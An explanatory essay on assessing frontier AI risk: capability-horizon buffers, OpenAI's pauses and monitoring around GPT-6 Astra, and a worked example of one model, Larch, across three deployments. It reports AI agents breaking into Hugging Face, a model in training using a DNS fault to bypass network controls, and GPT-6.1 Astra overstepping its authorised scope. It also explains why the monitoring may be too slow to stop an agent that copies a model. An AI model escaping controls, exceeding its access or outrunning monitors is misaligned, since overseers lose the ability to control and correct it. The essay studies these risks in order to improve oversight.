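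| Doubling time | Time to go from 4 to 16 hours | Highest safe horizon with six-monthly reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 8.8 hours |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5.7 hours |
| 89 days | 178 days | 3.9 hours |

The last column reverses the calculation to show the horizon at which six months would remain before the threshold is crossed. At the fastest rate, a developer whose best model has a 4-hour horizon would cross the 16-hour threshold a few days before its six-monthly review. The trend describes successive models, so a later model would probably be the one to cross the threshold, and the developer may already be using that model internally.

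The buffer also has to cover time for testing and for building safeguards. If that takes three months, a developer with six-monthly reviews needs a nine-month buffer. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 4-hour horizon leaves too little time.

The calculation needs a reasonably accurate estimate of the model's current level. If the true horizon is twice the measured one, the time left is one doubling time shorter than calculated, an error that is tolerable only when the threshold is many doublings away. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are too far apart for this calculation. With a threshold of 160 hours and a doubling time of four months, about 15 months are left if the horizon is 11.3 hours and less than 5 months if it is 71 hours. If the horizon is more than 270 hours, the model has already crossed the threshold.

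An assessor needs to know the least time that could remain before a model reaches a threshold, and a lower bound on the model's time horizon doesn't provide this. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which means that at most 13 months remained before the 160-hour threshold, and the model could already have reached it.

Google allows for some of this. It can base its alert thresholds on expert judgement as well as test results, and it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. It may also move an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than expected. But a company that raised the threshold every time a model reached it would soon have no buffer left, so it should have to record its reasons for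 each change.

An operator can give an agent control of a payment system in one step. Permissions therefore have no doubling time, and a safety margin measured in months doesn't protect against such a change. The only equivalent of that margin is a rule that someone must review the change before it takes effect.

### Astra's reassessment during development

OpenAI reassessed GPT-6 Astra before any customer could use it. The first pause followed an incident rather than a test result. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.

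On 7 August OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, Reuters reported. The company paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also extended its new monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, but required it only in reinforcement learning and evaluations for other models at Sol's level or above.

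On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some work on Astra already met the new requirements, but many workloads had not yet moved to the more secure environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because it could not complete the assessment without running the model.

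On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before it confirmed the level. That was the right order, because a model with these skills could do damage inside the company while evaluators were still collecting evidence. A rule that applied only before external release would have taken effect even later. But OpenAI wrote the new requirements, decided which workloads met them and chose when to resume, and its public account describes no outside check on those decisions.

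The new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it covers. It may also be too slow for some threats. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. In the tests by Air and colleagues, an agent needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a working copy of a model, so it might finish one before the pause. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this does not shorten the wait for that instruction.

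The pause in August did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, a research model in training used a fault in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to bypass the network controls and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The incident did not affect the finding that Astra had Critical cyber skills, but it invalidated any assessment that relied on the network controls.

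Eight days after this incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument from evidence about risk, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and was still writing the framework for it. But it already tracks signs of misalignment from one training step to the next to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. Such tracking could catch a change in propensity months before a test on the finished model would.

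According to OpenAI's November account of its procedures, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The model's access changes after each review, even if its weights stay the same. During research, frontier models train without a live internet connection. In internal use, staff can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring.

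These reviews therefore come just before the largest increases in access. They could miss smaller increases within a stage, such as access to one more database in the second month of internal use. A review can also end with a decision not to proceed. Reuters reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### One model in three deployments

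Suppose a paint manufacturer uses a model called Larch, whose weights stay the same all year. In January, staff can only chat with it. In April, Larch gets a terminal, the company's formula files and an account for ordering chemicals, and an employee approves each command. In September, eight agents running on Larch start working for a week at a time without approvals.

| Finding | January: chat only | April: tools with approval | September: week-long runs, no approval |
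|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of chemistry and hacking | Test | Keep | Keep |
| How much it helps a person cause harm | Test | Replace, because tools can improve the help | Keep, if the tools are the same |
| Length of task it can complete | Short trial with basic tools | Replace with a full test | Keep, if that test allowed long enough runs |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Test in conversation | Replace, testing commands as well as words | Replace, using long tasks |
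| What it can reach | Nothing directly | List accounts, files and networks | Update the list, including what agents can reach through one another |
| How often it oversteps | Little to test | Test | Replace |
| How often staff catch a harmful command | Does not apply | Test | Discard |

The findings about knowledge stay valid longest because they depend mainly on the model's weights. The findings about behaviour and supervision depend on the deployment, and the assessor can't adjust them for September simply by scaling them up.

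To see why, suppose that in April one command in 5,000 oversteps, that Larch proposes 500 commands a week, and that staff catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones. Then an expected 500 × 1/5,000 × 0.1 = 0.01 harmful commands get through each week, or about one every two years. In September, eight agents each run 5,000 commands a week without approval. At the same rate of overstepping, an expected 40,000 × 1/5,000 = 8 harmful commands get through each week. That is 800 times as many. The extra commands account for a factor of 80, and removing approval accounts for a factor of 10.

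The true number could be higher or lower than 8, because the assessor measured the rate on short tasks with a person present. Over a week, an agent is more likely to meet an obstacle, and eight agents may find a way to exchange messages. The assessor therefore has to measure the rate again with all eight agents running together for a full week. Because the agents can influence one another, each week counts as only one trial. Even after ten weeks without a failure, the assessor could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that failures occur in no more than about one week in four.

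Few companies will wait much longer than ten weeks. The manufacturer could start with copies of its formula files, an isolated network and an ordering account that can't submit orders, so that failures do little damage while it gathers evidence. It could then restore one permission at a time, starting with those whose effects it can reverse.

Larch's developer might never learn of the change in September, because the manufacturer turned off the approval step in its own settings. The April assessment should therefore list changes that would invalidate it: a new account or network, an end to approvals, runs longer than a day, or more than one agent at a time. Someone at the manufacturer has to check that list before anyone changes the settings.
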